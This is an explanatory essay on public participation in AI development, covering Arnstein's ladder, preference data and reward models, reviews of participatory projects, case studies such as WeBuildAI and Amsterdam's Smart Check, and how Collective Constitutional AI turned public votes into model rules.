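# Public Participation in AI Development: Oversight Committees, Community Data and the Evidence on Outcomes

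## What counts as public participation in AI, and how could one tell whether it works?

Participatory AI is AI development in which people outside the developing organisation help shape the system, its data or its rules. Some answer questions about how the system should behave, others supply or label its training data, and a few sit on bodies that review the developer's work. Participants may be stakeholders of any kind, meaning any person or group that affects the system or is affected by it. They may also come specifically from the affected community, the people subject to the system's decisions and errors whether or not they use it. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that help child-welfare agencies place children and estimate risk. Foster children belong to the affected community in this case because they live with the placement,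 even though a caseworker may be the one who reads the score.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the participatory methods now used in AI to the late 1970s, when researchers worked with Scandinavian trade unions that feared computers would replace or deskill their members. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), large American companies adopted similar methods for a different purpose. They had end users help design office technology because this made better products at lower cost, whether or not the users themselves gained anything.

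Researchers define participation differently. Birhane and colleagues describe how more than 49,000 paid online workers filtered and checked the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet, a dataset for training and testing image recognition. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of participatory projects, would exclude such work because it covers only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026), however, counts annotation as participation, a wider definition that includes people who shape a system's behaviour without any say over its purpose.

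### Where outsiders can enter

A hypothetical city builds a benefits algorithm with two parts. The first scores each housing-benefit claim for fraud risk, and a high score holds up payment until an investigator has checked the claim. The second is a chatbot, adapted from a commercial language model, that answers claimants' questions.

Outsiders could take part as early as the choice of problem, when claimants might argue that the city should first look for people who qualify for money but never apply. During data collection, they could notice that the files from one district are missing. During labelling, somebody has to decide which past claims were fraud and which were honest mistakes on a long form. An annotator (a person who labels data or rates a model's answers) who has filled in that form may decide differently from one who has not. The chatbot also needs a written rulebook and training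 on which answers people prefer, so claimants could help draft the rules or rate the answers. They could test both parts of the system for errors before release. The next decision is whether to switch the system on, and under what conditions. After release, outsiders can monitor the system by reporting harms and watching for declining accuracy.

In Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects, outsiders took part in formulating the problem in 85, governance in 72, evaluation in 57, training in 16 and model development in 9 (a project could count at several stages). The cases come from public documentation, found mainly through English and German sources, so the figures are not a complete count. For the largest models, cost is an obvious reason that participation is rare in training and development. Elmqvist and colleagues note that training one can cost more than a billion dollars, a barrier that no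 community process can realistically overcome, and they concentrate on systems that others build on top of such models. Even highly participatory processes often dissolve once the system is running, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI site that draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines.

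### Preference data, reward models and rulebooks

Preference data record which of several model answers people judged better. The developer shows an annotator a question, such as "Why has my payment stopped?", and two answers from the chatbot, perhaps a short one that gives a phone number and another that explains how to appeal. The annotator picks one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. A choice alone doesn't show the annotator's reason, so the record is the same whether the annotator rejected an answer as rude or as false.

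People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, then use its scores to train the language model. If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer about the stopped payment, the reward model will give it a lead of about 0.4 points, and training will push the chatbot towards short answers for everybody, including people who agree with the other 40%.

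A model rulebook is a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. A rulebook can be used directly in training. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, producing preference labels that would otherwise come from people. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note that a rulebook states norms explicitly, while human ratings convey them implicitly through many individual judgments. Norms are easier to object to when they are written down. Steingrüber and Baum also argue that neither technique is democratic in itself, because either experts or the affected public could write the principles or choose the ratings.

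### Arnstein's ladder

We can infer little about how much power participants have from the stage at which they join. The standard scale for measuring that power comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Her 1969 paper, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranks eight arrangements by how far citizens determine the result.

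The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. In manipulation, officials use a committee to collect signatures, and in therapy they treat the participants as the problem. In one of Arnstein's cases, a baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home, and the local agency answered the father's complaint by inviting him to child-care sessions. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold power of their own only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Here are four of the eight rungs, applied to the city's fraud score.

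| Rung | What the city sets up | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation (4th) | A survey of claimants and a public hearing | Claimants can stop nothing. The city may ignore every answer. |
| Placation (5th) | A nine-member advisory committee with two claimants, whom the city picks | The two can object, but seven others can outvote them and the city may decline the committee's advice. |
| Partnership (6th) | A joint board on which a claimants' association has five of eleven seats; no version goes live until the association and the city have settled their differences | Either side can block a release. Neither can change the ground rules alone. |
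| Delegated power (7th) | A board with its own budget and authority over the fraud score, on which claimants have six of eleven seats | Claimants can block or suspend the score, and the city has to bargain with them. The elected council can still cancel the programme. |

The committee in the second row is an advisory body, whose recommendations the developer may decline. The boards in the last two rows are binding bodies, because the city has committed to carrying out some of their decisions. Company oversight boards can be either kind. The partnership row draws on Philadelphia, where residents held five of eleven seats and a veto over what went to the city council. In New Haven, residents held eleven of twenty-one seats. The number of seats is therefore a poor guide to power on its own, since a veto lets a minority block proposals it could otherwise only vote against. But a veto does not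 let residents carry a plan through. City councils had the final say on every Model Cities plan, so in Arnstein's view none of these cities could reach full citizen control.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought that real life might have 150 rungs. The ladder ranks only power, so whether a higher rung brings better results has to be checked case by case. Arnstein took seriously the objection that residents might win control of a programme without enough money to make it succeed.

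A rung on Arnstein's ladder also doesn't specify who takes part. Arnstein cites a 1968 federal staff study which found that the residents involved in Model Cities came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed, the young or the poorest. One remedy is a representative sample, whose make-up matches a stated population on stated traits. Another is a diverse sample, which spans many backgrounds without matching the population's proportions. If 3% of the city's residents claim housing benefit, a representative sample of 1,000 residents will contain about 30 claimants, of whom perhaps one or two are blind. That sample can be used to estimate how many residents support the fraud score, but it is badly suited to finding out whether the online form works with a screen reader. For that, the city should recruit a dozen blind claimants,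 though their answers can't be used to estimate the percentage of residents who agree with them.

### Two reasons for asking

People defend participation for two reasons. The first, instrumental reason is that outsiders know facts and notice harms that developers miss. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few others in the area would do. The plan changed from consumer education to new credit institutions.

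A more mathematical version rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the theorem settles much for AI. Real judgments are seldom independent, and the same theorem could support relying on a panel of experts. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about values that led people to propose a vote.

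The second reason is that people are owed a say whatever the result. Steingrüber and Baum think the strongest form of this argument is based on coercion. They say its defenders must show that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it by other means. In their example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. By that test, the benefits algorithm is a much clearer case of coercion than most chatbots, because a claimant cannot have her claim assessed by another city's software. Participation still has limits as a source of legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues argue that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

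Official guidance tends to mix the two reasons. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* and found five expected benefits: rebalanced decision power, better understanding of the setting, earlier warning of risks, greater understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. Researchers can test for earlier warning, an instrumental benefit, by counting the faults that outsiders found and developers had missed. To test for rebalanced power, they need evidence about who had a right to take part, whether they did, and what they could block. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because the error rate could fall without claimants having a say, or stay the same after a fair vote.

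Trust is weak evidence that a process is participatory or that it works. The US National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a 2008 review of research on environmental decisions, describes an experiment in which 378 people read the same facts about a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Some also read that experts had planned the mission, while others read that the public had played an equal part. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. Participation-washing, which means presenting a process as participatory when it gave participants no influence, could therefore raise acceptance as much as real participation does.

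### Four kinds of result

Claims that participation "worked" can refer to four different things. For the benefits algorithm they might look like this:

1. Participation took place. The city held six workshops and 140 claimants came.
2. A decision changed. Claimants explained that people in temporary housing move often, and the city stopped treating frequent address changes as a sign of fraud.
3. The system's measured behaviour changed. On the same set of past claims, the new version wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, where the old one flagged 10%.
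4. People's lives changed. Fewer households fall behind on rent because the city held up a valid claim.

Attendance lists show whether people took part, and Arnstein complained that officials often measured nothing else. Showing that participation changed a decision requires linking what somebody said to what the developer then did. Mushkani's paper on traceable participation reports that an independent reviewer can rarely make that link. It proposes a public ledger that ties each contribution to a specific change and to a test that anyone can rerun on later versions of the system. The test would also show whether the system's behaviour changed.

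None of these results guarantees the next. The city could drop address changes from the score and find that it still flags the same people because of another input, such as the number of past landlords. Or the error rate could fall from 10% to 5% while the number of honest claims the software checks rises from 20,000 to 40,000, which would still leave 2,000 households wrongly flagged.

### Why changed lives are hard to show

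Evidence on the fourth kind of result is scarce partly because few projects have a comparison group. The National Academies found only a few experiments on participation with control groups and random assignment, and fewer still on environmental decisions. They concluded that participation was associated with better results on average, but much of the evidence came from asking participants, whose answers can mislead. In one comparison, people involved in eight negotiated rule-makings at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave better ratings on 13 of 15 measures than people involved in six conventional ones, yet lawsuits followed both kinds equally often. Participants who like one part of a process may also rate the rest more favorably, and sponsors who report on their own projects have a further reason to do so.

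Selection is the other difficulty. If a company runs its pilot where success looks likely, participation will look good. The bias can also run the other way. The National Academies describe a comparison of 20 estuaries in a participatory planning programme with 10 outside it. Stakeholders gave the programme's estuaries better ratings, but those estuaries did worse on a measure of how people actually cooperated, possibly because they had harder problems to begin with. Birhane and colleagues add that some benefits, such as new skills or a sense of empowerment, come slowly and are hard to measure, so a crude cost-benefit test may miss them.

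A good test in the invented city would start with, say, twenty benefit offices, each with a team adapting the software to local needs. Ten teams, chosen at random, would work with a panel of claimants, and the other ten would spend the same money on extra testing by experts. Each of the first ten teams would need its own panel. If they all used one panel's design, the city would be comparing two designs, and one unusually good panel could decide the outcome. An outside evaluator would choose the measures in advance (valid claims delayed, days without payment, rent arrears a year later) and take them from official records. Offices whose panels broke down would stay in the analysis. Comparing ten offices with ten would still reveal only a large difference, and the National Academies also note that it is hard to assemble enough separate processes for a statistical comparison.

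## How much influence do affected people have, and do systems built with them work better?

Researchers have mostly studied participatory AI one project at a time, without comparing it to similar projects run only by experts. The broadest evidence comes from reviews that collect many project descriptions and count who took part, at what stage and in which decisions. These reviews can show how much formal influence outsiders had, but not whether the resulting systems worked better. Evidence on that has to come from single cases.

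### What the reviews counted

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues searched a large computing library and the main AI conferences and found 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why the team involved people, what those people could affect, who chose them and what they did. They placed the answers on a four-step scale. People who are consulted state their preferences, those who are included discuss options that designers have already drawn up, those who collaborate help create the options, and those who own a project also decide how the process runs.

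Most of the projects were at the consulting end. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80, but they could influence the model itself in only 8, for example by suggesting which facts it should use or how high a score should trigger a decision. Teams wanted participants' help with the system's purpose in only 8 projects. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences through interviews, surveys or similar methods, 57 did so only once. If these teams had built the housing-benefit score, most would have asked claimants how to word the letter about a stopped payment, but not how high the score should be before payment stops.

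Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls people in this position "participation brokers" because they decide who gets to participate.

None of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants reject AI altogether, but they acknowledge that their search made this almost inevitable. If claimants persuade a city to hire more caseworkers instead of building software, there is no AI design project to publish a paper about. Reviews of AI projects therefore tend to miss the cases in which outsiders had the most influence.

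Other reviews found participation at different stages. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, gathered 95 projects through Google and YouTube searches in English and Spanish. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, collected 37 projects to study how teams recruit participants. Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects draws on Magana Arango and Shilton's 95, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

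| Review | What it let in | Where participation was most common or best developed |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 research papers on designing an AI system | User interface |
| Magana Arango and Shilton | 95 projects, chosen for variety, that involved people outside the core team | Defining the problem, interface design |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 projects, including some where people only supplied labour | Building datasets, deployment and monitoring |
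| Mushkani | 131 projects with a documented way to influence decisions | Defining the problem, governance, evaluation |

Much of the disagreement comes from the entry rules in the middle column. A review that counts data labelling as participation will find a lot of participation in datasets. Mushkani's rule excludes most data labelling and most one-off user tests, which also explains why the atlas looks so much more encouraging than the 80 papers. It classes 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. But because the atlas leaves out projects without influence, it can't be used to estimate how common influence is.

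Magana Arango and Shilton weren't trying to measure that either. They stopped searching when they no longer found new regions, theories or methods, and only 57 of the 95 projects they reviewed described their methods in enough detail to match them to a stage of development. Some records had also disappeared, including Colombia's AI policy website, which went offline when a new government took office. Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthy AI unproven.

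The 80 papers are therefore the best evidence on how often participants could decide anything, at least in published research up to 2023. According to Kallina and colleagues, researchers in a second review placed recent academic projects on Arnstein's ladder and also found that most gave participants little authority.

### What companies do

Companies publish less than universities about how they involve outsiders, so Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of them about one system they had worked on, and interviewed 10. They then compared the answers with the 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations.

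Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving stakeholders as a way to rebalance decision-making power, but only 11% of the practitioners cited giving affected people agency as a reason to involve them. More practitioners wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product more usable (48%).

Practitioners mostly involved customers and users, with typical end users taking part in 58% of cases. While 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, such as the foster children in the child-welfare example, but only 11% had involved them. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. However, 28% of the 130 practitioners is only about 36 people, and a test that small could miss a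 moderate difference.

Timing further limited affected people's influence. The most common methods were trying out prototypes (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the 10 interviewees had set a system's objective together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own management, or the customer's, had set it.

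The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it. If so, stakeholder involvement may be weaker in ordinary practice than in this sample.

### WeBuildAI: stakeholders' models vote on food deliveries

WeBuildAI is one of the few projects in which participants shaped the model itself. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Employees called dispatchers decided where each donation went. Each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose what was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would spread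 the food more fairly, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer ones can mean longer drives for volunteers.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working out this trade-off with 23 participants: 3 of the charity's staff, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple as one) and 6 donors. Each participant built a model of their own priorities.

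1. The researchers chose the factors, such as distance, the poverty rate among recipients and the time since the last donation. They took them from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned often and that had reliable data.
2. Participants looked at pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. An algorithm then fitted a weight to each factor so as to reproduce the person's choices.
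3. Participants who wanted more control could set the weights themselves. They later saw how both versions behaved and kept the one that represented them better.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

In step 2, the model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by the person's weight for it and adding up the results. Suppose a volunteer's model takes off 2 points for every mile and adds 1 point for every 10 percentage points of poverty. A pantry three miles away with 50% poverty scores −6 + 5 = −1. A pantry one mile away with 10% poverty scores −2 + 1 = −1. This volunteer would drive up to two more miles to reach an area with a poverty rate 40 percentage points higher.

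Step 4 uses the Borda rule. If there are *m* possible recipients, each model gives *m* − *k* points to the recipient it ranks *k*th. Here is an invented vote with three models and four pantries.

| Model of | Pantry A | Pantry B | Pantry C | Pantry D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a volunteer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a pantry worker | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a donor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **3** |

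Pantry B wins because everybody finds it acceptable, even though no model ranks it first. The software shows the dispatcher this ranking, each option's score, and its average rank among volunteers, donors and the other groups.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes an early stage of the same project, reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that their individual models predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A model's prediction would therefore differ from the choice of the person it represented in about one of every ten pairs.

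When Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff made decisions.

Participants changed the algorithm, since it uses the weights they chose. It is harder to say whether their participation made the distribution fairer. The researchers compared the algorithm with overworked dispatchers who often chose the convenient option, and an algorithm whose programmer had given poverty a positive weight might also have done better than they did. To find out whether participation made the difference, the researchers would have needed to test a version with weights chosen by experts alone. They also replayed old donations, which doesn't show whether volunteers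 would agree to the new drives.

The group that shaped the weights was narrow as well, although this project went further than almost any of the 80 in sharing control over a model. Fifteen people completed every individual session, including all 3 staff members but only 2 of the 6 donors. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these people seldom know how the food reaches them and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

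### Sepsis Watch: a hospital tool built with its users

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in 2018, uses deep learning to estimate from a patient's records whether sepsis is developing. A nurse monitors the estimates and phones the emergency doctor about patients who seem at risk.

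Magana Arango and Shilton report that clinicians judged the model's accuracy on known sepsis cases, that the developers tuned it in response, and that nurses helped design the interface. Patients did not take part. Kim and colleagues cite the project as an example of a team leaving out people who were hard to engage and whose connection with the tool was indirect. Patients never see the interface, but they suffer if the model misses a case or triggers unnecessary treatment.

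The clinicians' feedback directly influenced how the system behaved, which most of the 80 papers could not report. The clinicians also had power independent of any workshop, because a doctor who distrusts the estimates can ignore the phone call. This gave the hospital a strong practical reason to listen. Benefit claimants have no comparable power because they cannot ignore a decision to stop their payments.

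It is hard to show that participation improves care because it is hard to find a suitable comparison. Developers can hardly build a sepsis model without clinicians, who have to identify which past patients had sepsis. It is more useful to ask whether involving nurses in the design made staff act on the model's estimates more often or sooner. The hospital introduced the software together with a new task for its nurses, so a fall in deaths after the launch could come from the model, the extra attention, the design work or a general improvement in sepsis treatment. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare several wards with the same model and staffing, some using the interface nurses helped design and others using one designed by engineers alone.

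### Smart Check: a council objects and a city gives up

Amsterdam's Smart Check closely resembles the invented city's fraud score. The city wanted a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw (2025) reconstructed the project. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and past benefits, and excluded nationality and gender. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data to reduce this gap.

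The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to Smart Check, but the city still tested the model on real applications in 2023. In this pilot the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city then abandoned the model.

The pilot results explain why the city dropped Smart Check better than the objection from the benefit recipients' council does. The city ran the pilot despite that objection, and could have kept the system if the pilot had gone well. The council may still have mattered indirectly, by making officials readier to look for bias and to stop when they found it. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, had also given officials a strong reason for caution.

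The council and the developers were also partly answering different questions. Reweighting the data can reduce unequal errors between groups, but it doesn't address the objection that the city shouldn't score applicants for fraud risk at all. An advisory body can't force the city to consider that objection.

Whether ending the project did good depends on how often caseworkers, who went back to choosing the cases themselves, wrongly select applicants. Applicants whom Smart Check would have wrongly flagged are better off, but caseworkers may wrongly select others whom the model would not have flagged. Measuring the benefit requires error rates for both Smart Check and the caseworkers on the same applications.

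### The charge of participation-washing

All three projects listened to outsiders, and two let them help shape the model. Critics worry about processes that offer participants much less but make equally strong claims. The term participation-washing is closely associated with Mona Sloane and colleagues, who wrote *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). Kim and colleagues summarise the charge as being that designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically.

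Sloane and colleagues distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Rating a chatbot's answers for pay is work, and answering a survey about its tone is consultation. A company that describes either as sharing power is misrepresenting it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites an earlier review that found an even worse pattern. Researchers tried to correct participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which is close to what Arnstein called therapy.

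Part of the difficulty is that there are no agreed minimum standards for judging a participatory mechanism, as Birhane and colleagues noted in 2022. Delgado and colleagues developed their four-step scale partly in response. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to dispute a company's claim that a two-hour session was participatory.

The evidence doesn't justify calling all 80 papers participation-washing. Participants who redesigned an interface had real influence over it. A project becomes participation-washing when the team suggests that participants also approved the system's purpose, which nobody asked them about.

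People can also act without being invited. Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers use it to rate employers and support one another, and they benefit whether or not Amazon responds to them.

### What practitioners say in reply

Practitioners mostly accept that participation is shallow and say they can't do more. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on projects in their sample. Those in industry had to fit participation around targets set by senior management. Academics faced pressure to publish quickly, and many had to plan around students available for only one semester. One industry interviewee said that "participatory" often meant two hours with people, and that this was better than nothing.

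Participation takes more than the developers' own time. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, who explained that community organisations need money for their staff as well as their members, and that few funders pay to maintain a system once it is built. One regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders, but including it could have added years of ethics approval and other formalities. For *Co-Producing AI* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and colleagues held four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant said that monthly meetings with community members were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

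Much of this is convincing, and two hours may well be enough to discover that claimants misread a form. But a short session also lets the company say that it has consulted people, and the spacecraft experiment suggested that saying so can be enough to make the public more accepting.

Cost is a weaker explanation for what developers leave off the agenda. Asking twenty people what a system should be for takes about as long as asking them to test a prototype, and many companies already pay for prototype tests. The main expense comes if the answers call for a different product. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about possible bad publicity. Nearly half described difficulty getting colleagues to act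 on what stakeholders had told them, a problem that more money for workshops would not fix.

A generous budget doesn't guarantee a lasting system. Three of Kim and colleagues' five interviewees said that the nonprofits they had worked with were not using the algorithms. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the software obsolete. Some partners still gained funding, better record-keeping or a clearer understanding of AI. An evaluation needs to track these benefits as well as whether the algorithm is still in use, because partners may be satisfied with a project even if they no longer use its algorithm.

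### Can participation grow with the system?

Scale raises two separate problems for participation, too many decisions and too many people. An academic interviewed by Delgado and colleagues pointed out that participants can't vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go, when each decision has to be made in a minute or so. WeBuildAI addresses this first problem with a model that learns each person's priorities and votes for them. But the model keeps voting the same way after a new shelter opens or the person changes their mind, so somebody has to keep asking the people themselves.

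Some researchers go further and use language models to generate the opinions of imaginary users, so they don't have to recruit anyone. This defeats most of the purpose of participation. Simulated opinions may help predict what real claimants would dislike about a form, but the simulation involves no one who could lose a claim or refuse to take part.

Involving very large numbers of people is a harder problem. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about people whose link with AI is indirect, such as those whose online posts become training data. They argue that for participation to be meaningful, people must first be informed, then able to consent or refuse, and finally able to shape the outcome, with each step depending on the one before. A team can explain a food-delivery algorithm to 23 people in person, but developers with millions of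 contributors usually rely on terms of service, which few people could read and understand well enough to give informed consent. Most contributors to a large model are therefore not informed well enough for the later steps to be possible.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a technical way round this, in which many people or groups contribute separate models that work together as one system. The models could rank the options in a decision and combine their rankings with the Borda rule, as the stakeholders' models do in WeBuildAI. The researchers assembled and ran all their test systems themselves, and they say they have not implemented collective governance. They also suggest that such a system could weight votes by how much each model contributes. In the invented city, that would give a software company with ten useful models far more influence over the benefits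 algorithm than the claimants, most of whom would have no model to contribute.

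## How is public opinion turned into rules for a language model?

A written rulebook partly solves the problem of scale. A thousand people can vote on a few dozen rules, and a model trained on those rules then applies them in every conversation, so nobody has to vote on individual answers. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that experiments with public input into technology, by asking Americans to write rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank a chatbot's answers, and its researchers inferred from the rankings what rules those people might want. Staff at both companies made many choices in turning the participants' responses into rules, and some of those choices determined which opinions could count.

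### Who could vote in Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and geography. They did not set a quota for race because they relied on the company's demographic tools, which did not allow one. For privacy reasons, they chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, so their analysis can't show whether older or poorer participants wanted different rules.

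Two screening questions further limited the group to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced more spam. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since a March 2023 poll had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But the filter probably excluded many of that 58% too, because people can know of a product without having recently read about it and discussed it. Although the sample matched US adults on four traits, it over-represented people who already followed AI. A benefit claimant who had never read about chatbots could not take part, even though she might have to use one.

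### What people voted on

Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. In all they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper's own average of 34 is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

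The researchers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, because people in pilots without examples had often proposed things that no constitution could cover. They thought these seed statements probably didn't make much difference to the result. Yet at least nine of the 21 won participants' approval and appear in the finished constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of the nine drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The nine include rules against giving threatening or aggressive answers, endorsing torture, and giving information the model isn't very confident about.

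Moderators removed about three-quarters of the submissions, leaving 275. They took out duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and unintelligible statements, and reworded statements where they could. They also removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The technical reason was fair, but it meant that participants could vote on how the chatbot talks but not on what Anthropic should build it to do. Most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed also excluded the system's purpose from discussion.

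### Group-aware consensus

Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. They used this score instead of a plain majority vote to prevent a large group from imposing rules that a smaller one detests.

Polis finds the opinion groups from the votes alone. Picture a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the two dimensions along which the rows differ most, and places each participant as a point on a flat map. A clustering method then groups people whose points lie close together. In this exercise it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. (The paper's chart gives them 708 and 386 members, more than the 1,002 people recruited, so the sizes are approximate.)

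The score of a statement *s* is the product, across the groups, of the estimated probability that a random member agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is just too low. If 98% of the first group but only 40% of the second agree, the score is 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.39. That statement would be excluded even if the first group contained 90% of all participants, which would put overall support at 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 92%. Since no factor can exceed 1, a statement cannot be included if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree with it, even if everyone in the other group does. Only "agree" votes raise the score, so a "pass" vote lowers it as much as a "disagree" vote.

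The product also falls as the number of groups rises, because each new group multiplies it by a number no greater than 1.

| Number of groups | Score if 90% of every group agree | Support needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% |

A cut-off of 0.723 would therefore be much stricter in a country whose voters split into five groups. The number has no meaning outside this exercise, because it depended on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, which the company's staff had written. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, so a statement scoring 0.72 was left out. They matched the number of ideas to keep the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail.

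*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with how judges apply law, describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. That description is inaccurate in one respect, since a minority that votes as a bloc can keep a rule out. But the formula protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If 20 blind participants vote like everyone else on most statements, the software will scatter them across both groups, where their objection to a particular rule hardly lowers its score. And no minority can get a rule adopted without the others' support, so its power is only a veto, like the one Philadelphia's Model Cities residents had.

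The formula also removes the questions on which people disagree most. One of the researchers' seed statements was that the model should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won consensus between the groups, so the constitution has no rule on the matter. The model will still have to answer questions that involve this trade-off, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

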